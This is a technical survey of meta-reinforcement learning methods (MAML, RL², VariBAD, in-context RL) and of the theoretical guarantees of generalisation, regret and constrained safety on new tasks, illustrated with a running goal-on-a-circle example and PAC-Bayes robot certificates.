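# Meta-reinforcement learning and the missing guarantees of generalisation and safety on new tasks

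## How meta-reinforcement learning works and what a guarantee would have to say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. An agent may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to master one simple environment, and it often has to start over when the environment changes. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a single agent on many related environments so that it can learn a new one within a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as using a method that needs a lot of data to learn one that needs little. It also warns that the training takes far more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, and that a learning procedure fitted to one collection of environments may work less well on others. Whether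 anyone can prove a limit on that loss of performance before the agent meets a new environment depends on what they assume about that environment.

### Tasks and the two loops

In meta-reinforcement learning, a task is an environment modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a rule for where an episode starts. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to probabilities over actions. The agent follows its policy for an episode and collects rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$. Its return is their discounted total, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count less. Training tasks come from a task distribution $p(M)$, whose support is the set of tasks it can produce.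 These tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards or dynamics.

*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem that makes a good running example. The agent starts at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and has to reach a goal it cannot see, somewhere on the edge. At each step its reward is minus its distance from the goal, so it has to work out the direction from the rewards as it moves. In a harder variant, the reward stays at zero until the agent comes close. Each goal position is a separate task. Xiong and colleagues cut the circle into four regions and trained on one at a time. If an agent trains only on goals in the right-hand quarter, with every position there equally likely, the support of the training distribution is a 90-degree arc, and the other 270 degrees lie outside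 it.

Meta-training runs two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is adaptation: the agent faces one task for a trial of $H$ episodes and changes its behaviour in the light of what happens. The outer loop samples tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ that govern adaptation, so that later trials collect more return. In the notation of Beck and colleagues, slightly simplified, the outer loop maximises

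$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_k)\;\middle|\; f_\theta, M\right]\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the adaptation procedure, $\tau_k$ is the $k$-th episode of the trial, counted from zero, and $K$ is the number of opening episodes excluded from the objective. With $K=0$, the agent has to earn reward from its first step. A larger $K$ lets it explore freely at first, which encourages risk-taking because a disaster in those episodes does not lower the objective.

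The outer expectation is an average over tasks, weighted by how often training produces them. Goals on the left of the circle have weight zero. Two agents that behave identically on the right-hand quarter therefore get the same score, even if only one of them would search the left side sensibly.

### How the main methods adapt

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed to learn a good starting point. Their method, MAML, adapts by changing the network's weights. On a new task $M$ the agent runs a few episodes with its initial weights $\theta$, estimates which change of weights would raise its return, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ in that direction:

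$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \hat{J}_M(\theta)$$

This is an ordinary policy-gradient update, and it can be repeated with fresh episodes from the updated policy each time. Meta-training produces $\theta$. For each training task, the outer loop computes $\theta'$, collects a second batch of episodes with the updated policy, and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the return after the update. This requires differentiating through a gradient, because $\theta'$ already contains one. On the circle, $\theta$ would probably settle on a policy that heads roughly to the right with some scatter. Episodes that stray towards the goal score higher, so the update shifts the policy towards the goal.

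The update rule also applies to goals outside the right-hand quarter. An agent that keeps taking gradient steps towards a goal at the top of the circle is doing ordinary reinforcement learning from an unusual starting point. Researchers therefore call gradient-based methods consistent, meaning that under ideal conditions, including unlimited data, these methods would find the best policy for any task.

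Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained an agent that adapts to new tasks without changing its weights. The agent is a recurrent neural network with an internal memory, the hidden state, that it updates at every step. Its inputs are the current state, its last action, the last reward, and a flag marking the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial and resets only when a new task begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximise return over the whole trial, which corresponds to $K=0$ above. The weights are then frozen, and the agent stores whatever it learns about a new task in the hidden state. To achieve a high total return over several episodes, the agent must find out early which task it faces, so training encourages exploration without a separate term for it in the objective, as *Meta-Learning and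 Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes explicit.

Duan and colleagues tested this on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown payout probabilities. On 1,000 problems, each with 10 arms and 100 pulls, they report an average reward of 83.5 for RL² and 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a rule that is provably optimal in an idealised version of the problem. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9 and the approximation 463.7. RL² scored close to the hand-designed procedure, but the optimality proof does not apply to the learned one.

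Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, kept the frozen weights and made the agent's uncertainty explicit. Their starting point is the belief, the agent's probability distribution over which task it is facing. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, write its update out by Bayes' rule. If $b_t(z)$ is the belief in task $z$, and $O_z(o\mid x,u)$ is the probability that task $z$ yields observation $o$ after action $u$ in state $x$, then

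$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{O_z(o\mid x_t,u_t)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}O_{z'}(o\mid x_t,u_t)\,b_t(z')}$$

A policy is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected return given both the current state and its belief about the task. It explores only as far as exploring is expected to increase that return in the time left.

Such a policy can be computed exactly only in tiny problems, so VariBAD learns an approximation with three networks. An encoder reads the history and outputs a distribution over a short vector $m$ that represents the task. A decoder has to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial from $m$, including future ones, so $m$ must capture what distinguishes one task from another. The policy receives the current state and the encoder's output. On a new task, the agent runs only the encoder and the policy, with no gradient steps. In a small gridworld with a hidden goal, Zintgraf and colleagues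 found that from the third episode on, the learned agent matched a policy that knew the goal, while a Bayes-optimal agent matched it from the second.

On the circle, the belief starts out spread evenly over the right-hand arc. A reward reading at the centre carries no information, because every goal is at distance 1. After one step to the right, the distance leaves at most two candidates, mirror images above and below the horizontal, and a step off that line shows which one is correct. If the goal is instead at the top of the circle, the same first step gives a distance that no training goal could have produced, and the initial belief gave that goal no weight. Xiong and colleagues conclude more generally that context-based methods, which adapt by conditioning a fixed network on its history, have no guarantee that the network can encode such a task or that its fixed weights can interpret the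 result, even with infinite data.

### In-context reinforcement learning

Work in the RL² line is now called in-context reinforcement learning, and it mostly uses transformers, the architecture behind large language models, instead of recurrent networks. The name comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, by Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022). They ran a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved each complete learning history, from the first poor attempts to competence. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in those histories, with a context long enough to span several episodes. Because the actions improve over the course of a history, a network that predicts them accurately has to output somewhat better actions than those in its context. On a new task, the trained network improves from episode to episode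 with its weights frozen.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning operationally. The agent acts according to $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,C_t)$, where the context $C_t$ holds its interaction history and other evidence about the task, and $\theta$ stays fixed at test time. The context must contain evidence that improves later decisions, so reading a prompt is not enough to qualify.

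How such a network generalises is less clear. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach back to RL² and groups systems by training method. Some imitate stored data, as Laskin and colleagues' system did, and others train by reinforcement, as RL² did. For the early systems, the survey mentions the hypothesis that the network identifies the most similar training task and acts as if it were in that one. If so, on the circle it would walk to the nearest point of the right-hand arc and stop there. Newer systems seem to generalise further, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

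Recent work trains language models in the same way. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model up to three attempts at each problem. After every failure, the model wrote a reflection that was added to the context for the next attempt. The training objective credits an action with the rewards of later attempts as well as its own, at a discount of 0.6 per attempt, so a failed first attempt that turns up useful information still receives some reward. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also trains across episodes. Earlier studies had found that language models without such training explored bandit problems erratically. For the question of guarantees, these systems belong with RL² and VariBAD because they adapt through the input to a fixed network, and the training tasks shape how the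 network uses that input.

### Three kinds of new task

People use "unseen task" for situations that differ a good deal in what one can prove about them. The mildest is a fresh draw from the training distribution, such as another random point on the right-hand arc. The agent has probably not met that exact point, but the same process generated it. This is an in-distribution task, the kind Finn and colleagues had in mind when they proposed to measure MAML on new tasks sampled from $p$.

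The frequencies may also change while the support stays the same. Suppose nine goals in ten now fall within the top ten degrees of the arc. Training could have produced every one of these goals, but a search strategy tuned to an even spread is no longer the best one, and average return can drop sharply if the agent is weak in that region. The bandit test of Laskin and colleagues is of this type. The rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time at evaluation. Laskin and colleagues call the evaluation out of distribution, which is right in the sense that the distribution changed. But by their description, about one training problem in twenty already favoured the even arms, so training could have produced the individual test problems.

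A goal at the top of the circle, or on the left, is outside the support. Xiong and colleagues reserve the term out-of-distribution for this case, tasks with $p_{\text{train}}(M)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(M)>0$. (Where goals vary continuously, $p$ has to mean a density, since any exact angle has probability zero.)

A task outside the support can still be close to the training tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, measure the distance between two tasks as the largest difference among their rewards, costs, starting distributions and transition probabilities. On the circle only the rewards differ, and the distance between two tasks is the straight-line distance between their goals. A goal one degree past the end of the training arc is about 0.017 from the nearest training task, while a goal at the far left is about 1.85 away.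 The agent will probably cope with the nearer goal, but this has not yet been proved. Its actions depend on the rewards it observes, and a neural network's output can change abruptly when an input is slightly beyond anything it was trained on.

### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee for a meta-trained agent is a theorem that specifies five things: its assumptions, the quantity it bounds, the limit on that quantity, the probability that the limit holds, and whether it holds on average over tasks or for each task. How useful the theorem is depends on these choices.

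A guarantee depends first on assumptions about where the new task comes from. It may also depend on assumptions about how many training tasks there were, whether they were drawn independently, how large the rewards are, and whether the training algorithm reached the optimum. Practitioners can check some of these, but they can't confirm in advance that the next task will come from the training distribution unless they control the process that generates it.

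The quantity deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Many theorems are generalisation bounds. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, for example, bounds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_{\text{train}}(\theta)-J_{\text{test}}(\theta)\right]$$

the expected drop in return between the sampled training tasks and the test distribution. A small drop does not mean a good agent. An agent that stands still at the centre of the circle is always at distance 1 from the goal, wherever the goal is, so its return is the same on every task and its drop is exactly zero, even outside the support. The bound becomes informative only together with a high return in training. It can also be vacuous: with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$ no return exceeds 100, so a proof that the drop is at most 150 holds for every possible agent.

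Regret, the return lost against a stated benchmark policy, does not have the first of these weaknesses. Ni and Kamgarpour add up, over the successive policies $\pi_k$ that the agent deploys on the test task, the shortfall against the best policy for that task that respects the safety limit:

$$\text{Reg}=\sum_{k}\left[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_k)\right]_+$$

The motionless agent does badly here, but how well an agent does depends on the policy it is compared with. An agent that has to search for the goal will generally do worse than a policy that already knows where the goal is, because that policy has no need to explore. The same agent might do as well as the Bayes-optimal policy, which also has to search.

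A guarantee also has to specify what its probability is taken over, since chance enters in the choice of training tasks, the choice of the new task, and what happens during the episodes. Liu's result is an expectation over the training draws and an average over test tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a high-probability result about the particular task the agent faces, assuming that it comes from the training distribution; a small chance of failure remains, and unusual tasks may account for it. A bound on the average is weaker than a guarantee for each task. In the circle example, a theorem that limits the average failure rate on the training arc to 1% still allows certain failure on every goal in a strip 0.9 degrees wide. Similarly, a household robot with a low average failure rate across kitchens could fail every time in some people's homes.

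Liu includes a term for the mismatch between the training and test task distributions, which is zero only when the two are the same. A separate result covers test tasks that are a subset of the training tasks.

### What safety adds

Researchers formalise safety by adding a cost to the task alongside the reward and limiting that cost, which gives a constrained MDP. Suppose the floor of the circle has a hole whose location varies from task to task. "The agent stays out of the hole" could then mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. The most popular limits the expected total cost, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le\xi$. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest formulations require the cost to stay within its threshold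 at every step with probability 1.

Limiting expected cost is different from limiting the probability of ever being unsafe. Suppose one agent falls into the hole in one episode out of a hundred and spends ten steps there, while another spends a single step there in ten episodes out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so both meet or both fail any undiscounted expected-cost limit, but their chances of being unsafe at some point are 1% and 10%. The probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this bound, with a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ for each unsafe state and a credit of $\delta/(T+1)$ for each safe one. If the expected undiscounted total over an episode is at most zero, the chance of ever being unsafe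 is at most $\delta$. However, an agent can meet the $\delta$ limit and still fail the cost limit.

Li and colleagues object that expected-cost limits let the agent violate safety at particular states, and they ask instead for safety at every state the agent visits, with high probability. But that probability is taken over the task distribution as well as over events within a task, so the requirement still averages across tasks, and an agent could meet it while falling into the hole every time on some rare task.

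The other choice is when the limit applies. Ni and Kamgarpour note that some methods guarantee only that the policy at the end of adaptation is safe, not the exploration before it. This matters for MAML because its first episodes on a new task run on the initial weights, before the agent has learned anything about where that task's hole is. Ni and Kamgarpour define exploration as safe if every policy the agent deploys satisfies the constraint. Their constraint is an expected discounted cost, however, so each policy can satisfy it while individual episodes exceed the limit. A different guarantee could apply to every state but cover only the final policy.

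Existing guarantees of return and safety on new tasks all depend on assumptions that relate the new task to the training tasks, for instance that both come from one distribution, that the shift between them has a known size, or that a single policy is safe on every task that could arise. No theorem guarantees good performance or safety on an arbitrary new task within a limited amount of experience.

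## Theorems about new tasks drawn from the training distribution

Guarantees are easiest to obtain when a new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. Theorems exist for this case, but they vary widely in strength. One requires more than a hundred billion training tasks to give a useful bound in a toy problem, while another certifies a robot's obstacle avoidance after a hundred training environments.

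### Counting the policies that training could produce

Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, asked how many training tasks an agent needs for a low cost in training to imply a low cost on a new task from the same distribution. They use costs instead of rewards, and the agent acts for $T$ steps, each costing at most $C_{\max}$. It chooses each action from the whole history, so it can adapt as RL² does. The agent can practise without limit on $N$ independently drawn training tasks. Training returns the policy with the lowest average cost over those tasks. Regret is the extra cost compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, averaged over new tasks.

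The basic bound takes a few lines to derive. For one fixed policy, the cost on a random task lies between 0 and $C_{\max}T$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that its average over $N$ tasks is more than $\epsilon$ away from its true mean is at most $2\exp(-2N\epsilon^2/(C_{\max}T)^2)$. But training selects a policy after seeing the tasks, so the averages have to be accurate for every policy at once. Adding up the failure chances over a set $\Pi$ of possible policies multiplies the expression by $|\Pi|$. Setting the total equal to $\delta$ fixes $\epsilon$. The selected policy may look better than it is by $\epsilon$, and the Bayes-optimal policy may look worse than it is by $\epsilon$, so the regret is at most $2\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

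$$\text{regret}\;\le\; C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The problem is that $\Pi$ is very large. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $C$ possible cost values, each step can extend the history in $SAC$ ways, so there are about $(SAC)^T$ histories. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each history, so there are about $A^{(SAC)^T}$ policies. The logarithm of this number is about $(SAC)^T \log A$, which is still exponential in $T$.

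With 2 states, 2 actions, 2 cost values and 10 steps, there are $8^{10}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ histories, and $\ln|\Pi|\approx 8^{10}\ln 2\approx 7.44\times10^8$. For the bound to keep regret below a tenth of the maximum cost, $2\ln|\Pi|/N$ must be at most 0.01, so $N$ must be at least $200\times7.44\times10^8\approx1.49\times10^{11}$. Requiring 99% confidence adds only about a thousand tasks. With a million training tasks, the bound is vacuous because it is about 39 times the largest cost the agent could incur.

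Some exponential growth in the number of training tasks is unavoidable. Tamar and colleagues construct a family of $2^T$ tasks, each labelled by a binary number with $T$ digits. The agent sees one digit per step, with a tiny chance of error in each. Its actions have no effect until the end, when it picks one of two options. One carries a penalty of 1 and the other carries none, and an arbitrary rule determines which is which for each label. If training uses $2^T$ random draws, about 37% of the labels never come up. For $T=10$ that is roughly 376 of the 1,024. On a new task with one of those labels, the agent has no evidence about which option avoids the penalty, even if it reads the number correctly. For the worst rule it errs at least half the time on such labels, which gives a regret of about 0.18.

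The result depends on the rule being arbitrary. If similar labels tended to share the same free option, an agent could generalise from the labels it had seen, and real collections of tasks probably have some such regularity. The construction rules out only an efficient guarantee that assumes nothing beyond a common distribution. It also leaves a wide gap between a thousand or so tasks and 149 billion.

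With continuous costs or rewards, the finite count fails. Tamar and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Consider a policy that tries both actions and checks whether the resulting pair of rewards appears among the training tasks. If it does, the policy settles on the better action, and otherwise on the worse one. This policy does as well in training as a sensible policy that tries both actions, but it fails on essentially every new task. The circle problem also has continuous rewards, so the bound applies to it only after the rewards are rounded.

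Counting policies gives a looser bound than necessary when there are few possible tasks. If the distribution can produce only $m$ different tasks, it is enough for the training sample to match their $m$ frequencies closely. A short calculation shows that the expected regret of the policy with the best training average is then at most $C_{\max}T\sqrt{m/N}$. With a hundred training draws per possible task, this bound is a tenth of the maximum regret. In the two-state example, if all transitions and costs are deterministic, only 256 tasks exist, so 25,600 draws are enough to reach that level. This is consistent with the lower bound, because $m$ is $2^T$ in the binary-number family. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (Rimon, Tamar and Adler, 2022) also starts from the tasks, using density estimation to fit a probability distribution to the sampled tasks.

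### Stability through regularisation

Tamar and colleagues' remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective. At every step, the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 if the policy always takes the same action after a given history, and smallest if it chooses evenly among the actions. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from committing to one action based on a history that only one training task produced.

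The aim is to prove stability, which means that removing one of the $N$ training tasks barely changes the resulting policy. The training cost is then a reliable estimate of the cost on new tasks. Let $d$ be the distance between the policies trained with and without some task. Tamar and colleagues prove that the regularised objective grows at least quadratically away from its minimum, so on the full training set the policy trained without the task scores worse than the other by at least $\lambda d^2$, up to a constant. The two training sets differ in only one task out of $N$, so it can score worse by at most $Ld/N$, where $L$ measures how quickly cost changes with the policy. Together these bounds give $d\le L/(\lambda N)$. Quadratic growth is the hard part to prove, because earlier stability proofs obtained it from convexity and the expected cost of an MDP is not a convex function of the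 policy.

For a finite set of tasks in which the rarest has probability $p_{\min}$, the resulting bound is, leaving out some much smaller terms,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2\lambda T+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2T^2}{2N\delta}+\frac{24\,C_{\max}^3T^3A}{\delta\lambda N p_{\min}}}$$

This bound does not grow exponentially in $T$. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, two actions and costs of at most 1. With the best choice of $\lambda$, guaranteeing regret below a tenth of the maximum with 95% confidence takes about $1.3\times10^{10}$ training tasks for 10 steps and $2.6\times10^{10}$ for 20. For the same change in $T$, the policy-counting bound rises from $1.5\times10^{11}$ to $1.6\times10^{20}$. The scaling is better, but the numbers are still too large to be usable. For 100 tasks, the frequency argument limits expected regret to the same level with about 10,000 draws.

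Regularisation also adds the term $2\lambda T$ to the bound, because the agent now optimises something other than its cost. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this term but weakens the stability. Tamar and colleagues illustrate the bound with $\lambda=1$, but if costs are at most 1, this term alone is then twice the largest possible regret. If $\lambda$ shrinks as $N^{-1/3}$, the whole bound goes to zero as the number of training tasks $N$ grows. If the set of tasks is not finite, the theorem also needs the assumption that no history is more than $D$ times as likely in one task as in another under the same policy. $D$ can grow exponentially with $T$, and it is infinite if a new task can lead to histories that the training tasks cannot produce.

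All these bounds also do not account for what the agent can learn from earlier episodes of the same task. In the binary-number family, an agent that plays several episodes of one task can pick an option at the end of the first episode, see the result, and make no further mistakes, even without any training tasks.

### What interaction with the new task can add

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses two benchmarks: the single policy that performs best on average over the task distribution, and the best policy for the particular task the agent faces, which is much harder to match.

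An agent generally cannot match the best policy for a new task without interacting with that task. Ye and colleagues prove this with $m$ tasks that last one step each. In task $i$, action $i$ gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives 0. A policy that takes action $i$ with probability $q_i$ has an average reward of $\sum_i p_iq_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of task $i$. This is at most the largest $p_i$. The best policy for each task gets a reward of 1, so with ten equally likely tasks every fixed policy falls short by at least 0.9 on average. More training doesn't help, because the agent cannot tell which task it is in.

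Reaching the average benchmark takes far fewer training tasks if the policy has no memory. For policies that depend only on the current state and the step number, Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best average using on the order of $TSA/\epsilon^2$ training tasks when total reward is at most 1. In the two-state example, that is about 4,000 tasks for $\epsilon=0.1$, before constants and logarithms. Memory accounts for most of the difference between this figure and 149 billion. A context-based agent needs memory to adapt, but memory also vastly increases the number of policies that could fit the training tasks by chance.

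Now suppose the agent may play $H$ episodes on the new task, with regret measured against the best policy for that task. At best, training provides exact knowledge of the task distribution. Ye and colleagues show that in hard cases even this reduces long-run regret by at most a constant factor. Their hard case is a bandit problem in which the arms' average payouts can be any numbers between 0 and 1, with a density that is positive everywhere. They compare an algorithm that is given the exact distribution with a standard rule that is given only the number of pulls and favours arms it has rarely tried. As the number of pulls grows, the first algorithm's regret is at least 1/16 of the second's, however sharply the distribution is peaked. The knowledge from training is fixed, but the precision needed to keep regret low increases with the number of pulls, so eventually almost all the useful information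 comes from the task itself.

This limit applies only in the long run. On the first pull the informed algorithm can choose well while the other has to guess, and meta-reinforcement learning is mostly about the first few attempts. For a fixed number of episodes, Ye and colleagues propose Policy Collection-Elimination. In training, this algorithm samples many tasks, computes a near-optimal policy for each, and tests every policy on every sampled task. It then keeps a small collection of policies, each with a recorded value, so that for nearly every sampled task, some policy in the collection is near-optimal and earns about its recorded value.

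On the new task, the agent runs the policy with the highest recorded value and compares its average return with that value. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the agent discards the policy and tries the one with the next-highest value. This order works because, as long as a suitable policy remains in the collection, the policy being run has a recorded value at least as high as the suitable one's. If its actual return matches its recorded value, it is near-optimal too.

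Let $m_\delta$ be the smallest number of tasks that together have probability at least $1-\delta$, with $\delta=1/\sqrt{H}$. The expected regret is of order $\sqrt{m_\delta H}$, up to logarithms and an additive $m_\delta$, compared with $\sqrt{TSAH}$ for the best algorithms that start from nothing. In an environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per episode, where 20 tasks have almost all the probability, the square-root term shrinks by a factor of about 160. Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{m_\delta H}$ on every distribution. Because the bound is an average over tasks, the agent can still do badly in every episode of a task outside the covered fraction, for which the collection may have no suitable policy. Later work adds a safety constraint to the same algorithm.

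### Identifying the task first

Ordinary reinforcement learning already achieves regret that grows as $\sqrt{H}$, so Policy Collection-Elimination changes the multiplier but not the rate. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) ask when training can improve the rate itself. They assume perfect training, meaning that the agent has a complete description of each of $m$ possible tasks and only has to find out which one it is in. Their regret bounds hold for each of the $m$ tasks, not just on average.

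Even with this knowledge, $\sqrt{H}$ is unavoidable in the worst case, because two tasks can be so alike that telling them apart takes a very long time. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a separation condition, which requires that any two tasks have some state and action after which the probabilities of the next state differ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$, summed over states. Mutti and Tamar adapt that paper's algorithm to tasks with episodes and call it identify-then-commit. The algorithm takes two candidate tasks, finds the state and action where they differ most, and goes there repeatedly to collect samples. It eliminates the candidate that makes those samples less likely, and repeats the process until one candidate is left. It then runs the best policy for that candidate in all remaining episodes.

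The regret is of order $Tm^2\log(mH)/\Delta^4$, up to further logarithms. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes multiplies $\sqrt{H}$ by ten but only doubles $\log H$. The factor $m^2$ arises because there are $m-1$ eliminations, and in each one the agent may have to try up to $m$ routes to the informative state, since it does not yet know which task's dynamics apply.

Mutti and Tamar then prove that separation alone cannot bring the dependence on $m$ below linear. In their hard case, the agent chooses among $m$ options with almost equal rewards, and the task determines which one is slightly better. Comparing these options directly takes too long. Visiting another group of states identifies the task much sooner but gives less reward, so a good algorithm has to accept a loss that adds up to at least order $Tm\log(H)/\Delta$. A linear dependence is a serious limitation when tasks vary in many ways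 at once, since ten independent yes-or-no features give 1,024 tasks.

Stronger assumptions about the set of tasks reduce the $m^2$ dependence. If the tasks form $k$ clusters of at most $n$ tasks each, and one test can distinguish each cluster from the rest, the agent can identify the cluster first, and $k^2+n^2$ replaces $m^2$. For 100 tasks in 5 clusters of 20, that is 425 instead of 10,000. Mutti and Tamar compare this to a film recommender that identifies a user's favourite genre before suggesting titles. If a single easily reached test can always split the remaining candidates into two sizeable groups, the agent can follow a decision tree, and the dependence on $m$ becomes logarithmic. With nearly even splits, 100 tasks need about seven tests. The dependence is also logarithmic if a few "revealing" policies visit all the informative states whatever the task is. The circle problem resembles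 this case because two well-chosen steps can locate any goal on the training arc, although the theorems concern tasks that differ in their dynamics.

### Certificates for robot policies

Generalisation bounds in reinforcement learning can be non-vacuous, even though the policy-counting bound is vacuous. The best example is *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), which computed guaranteed success rates for robot controllers in new environments and then measured the actual rates.

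PAC-Bayes theory applies to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Before training, one fixes a starting distribution $P_0$, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution $P$, and in each new environment the robot uses a policy drawn at random from $P$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training environments,

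$$\text{cost in new environments}\;\le\;\text{training cost}+\sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Both costs are averages, and $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point, the prior $P_0$. It replaces the logarithm of the number of policies. Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the right-hand side, so moving away from the prior helps only if it lowers the training cost enough to outweigh the increase in the divergence term. The bound holds for any prior, though a poor one usually makes it looser.

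In their first experiment a simulated vehicle had to steer between 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It had 50 possible steering rules, all equally likely under the prior, so the divergence could not exceed $\ln 50\approx3.9$. The corresponding quantity in the two-state example was 744 million. The other experiments used a version with ten adjustable steering parameters, a neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp an object from a depth image, and a small drone. Majumdar and colleagues report these results, with a slightly tighter form of the bound and 99% confidence throughout:

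| Problem | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 steering rules | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Vehicle, 50 steering rules | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Vehicle, 50 steering rules | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Vehicle, ten steering parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping with a neural network | 2,000 objects | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone among obstacles | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

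The certificates are conservative by 1 to 15 percentage points and tighten with more data. Training for a certificate did not harm performance. The certified grasping network succeeded on 82.0% of new objects, compared with 78.0% for a network with the same architecture trained without the divergence term.

The drone result is weaker evidence than the simulations. A drone with a true success rate of 75% would complete at least 18 of 20 flights about one time in eleven. The certificate also applies to the simulated distribution of environments, and the theorem does not connect that distribution to the obstacles in the real netted flight area. All of these certificates concern averages across environments, not individual environments.

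The main limitation for meta-reinforcement learning is that these controllers don't adapt to a new environment and have to work in it immediately. The theorem doesn't rule out adaptation, because it allows policies that depend on the history of sensor readings, and a recurrent agent's whole trial on a new task could count as one run. But it is hard to obtain a useful bound for a large network that has moved far from its prior. Majumdar and colleagues name a combination with MAML as future work, and in 2021 Tamar and colleagues knew of no PAC-Bayes theory for meta-reinforcement learning.

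*Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models* (2021) extends the approach by using generative models to build a better prior and a limited number of real environments to compute the certificate. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), roboticists increasingly use such bounds both to certify policies and as training objectives. Recent work also applies PAC-Bayes methods to reinforcement learning more generally, including *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) and *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025). The latter develops certificates for agents in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value.

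A developer who can draw new tasks at will can get a simpler guarantee by testing the agent. Suppose the developer freezes a meta-trained agent, runs it on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution, and sees no failures. The true failure rate is then below 0.46% with 99% confidence, because a higher rate would produce no failures in 1,000 tasks less than 1% of the time. This works for MAML, RL² or VariBAD, regardless of network size or how training went. PAC-Bayes reuses the training environments and needs no separate test set, which is an advantage when environments are scarce. If a simulator generates the tasks, the developer can measure average performance on in-distribution tasks directly.

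### Independent draws and exact solutions

Nearly all of these results assume that the training tasks and the new task are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Mutti and Tamar instead assume that the new task is on a list that the agent knows completely. A simulator can be built to draw tasks independently from one distribution, but real-world data often don't meet that assumption. A thousand kitchens from ten apartment blocks contain much less information than a thousand kitchens chosen separately, but putting $N=1{,}000$ into the formulas would give the same certificate for both. The test on fresh tasks has the same weakness.

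Most of the theorems also concern small finite problems, or training procedures that find an exact optimum. Tamar and colleagues analyse the exact minimiser of the training objective, which they note is intractable to compute even for medium-sized problems. Ye and colleagues assume a subroutine that returns a near-optimal policy for any training task. The PAC-Bayes bound does not require an exact optimum and applies to problems with continuous states and camera images, but researchers have mostly used it for policies that do not adapt.

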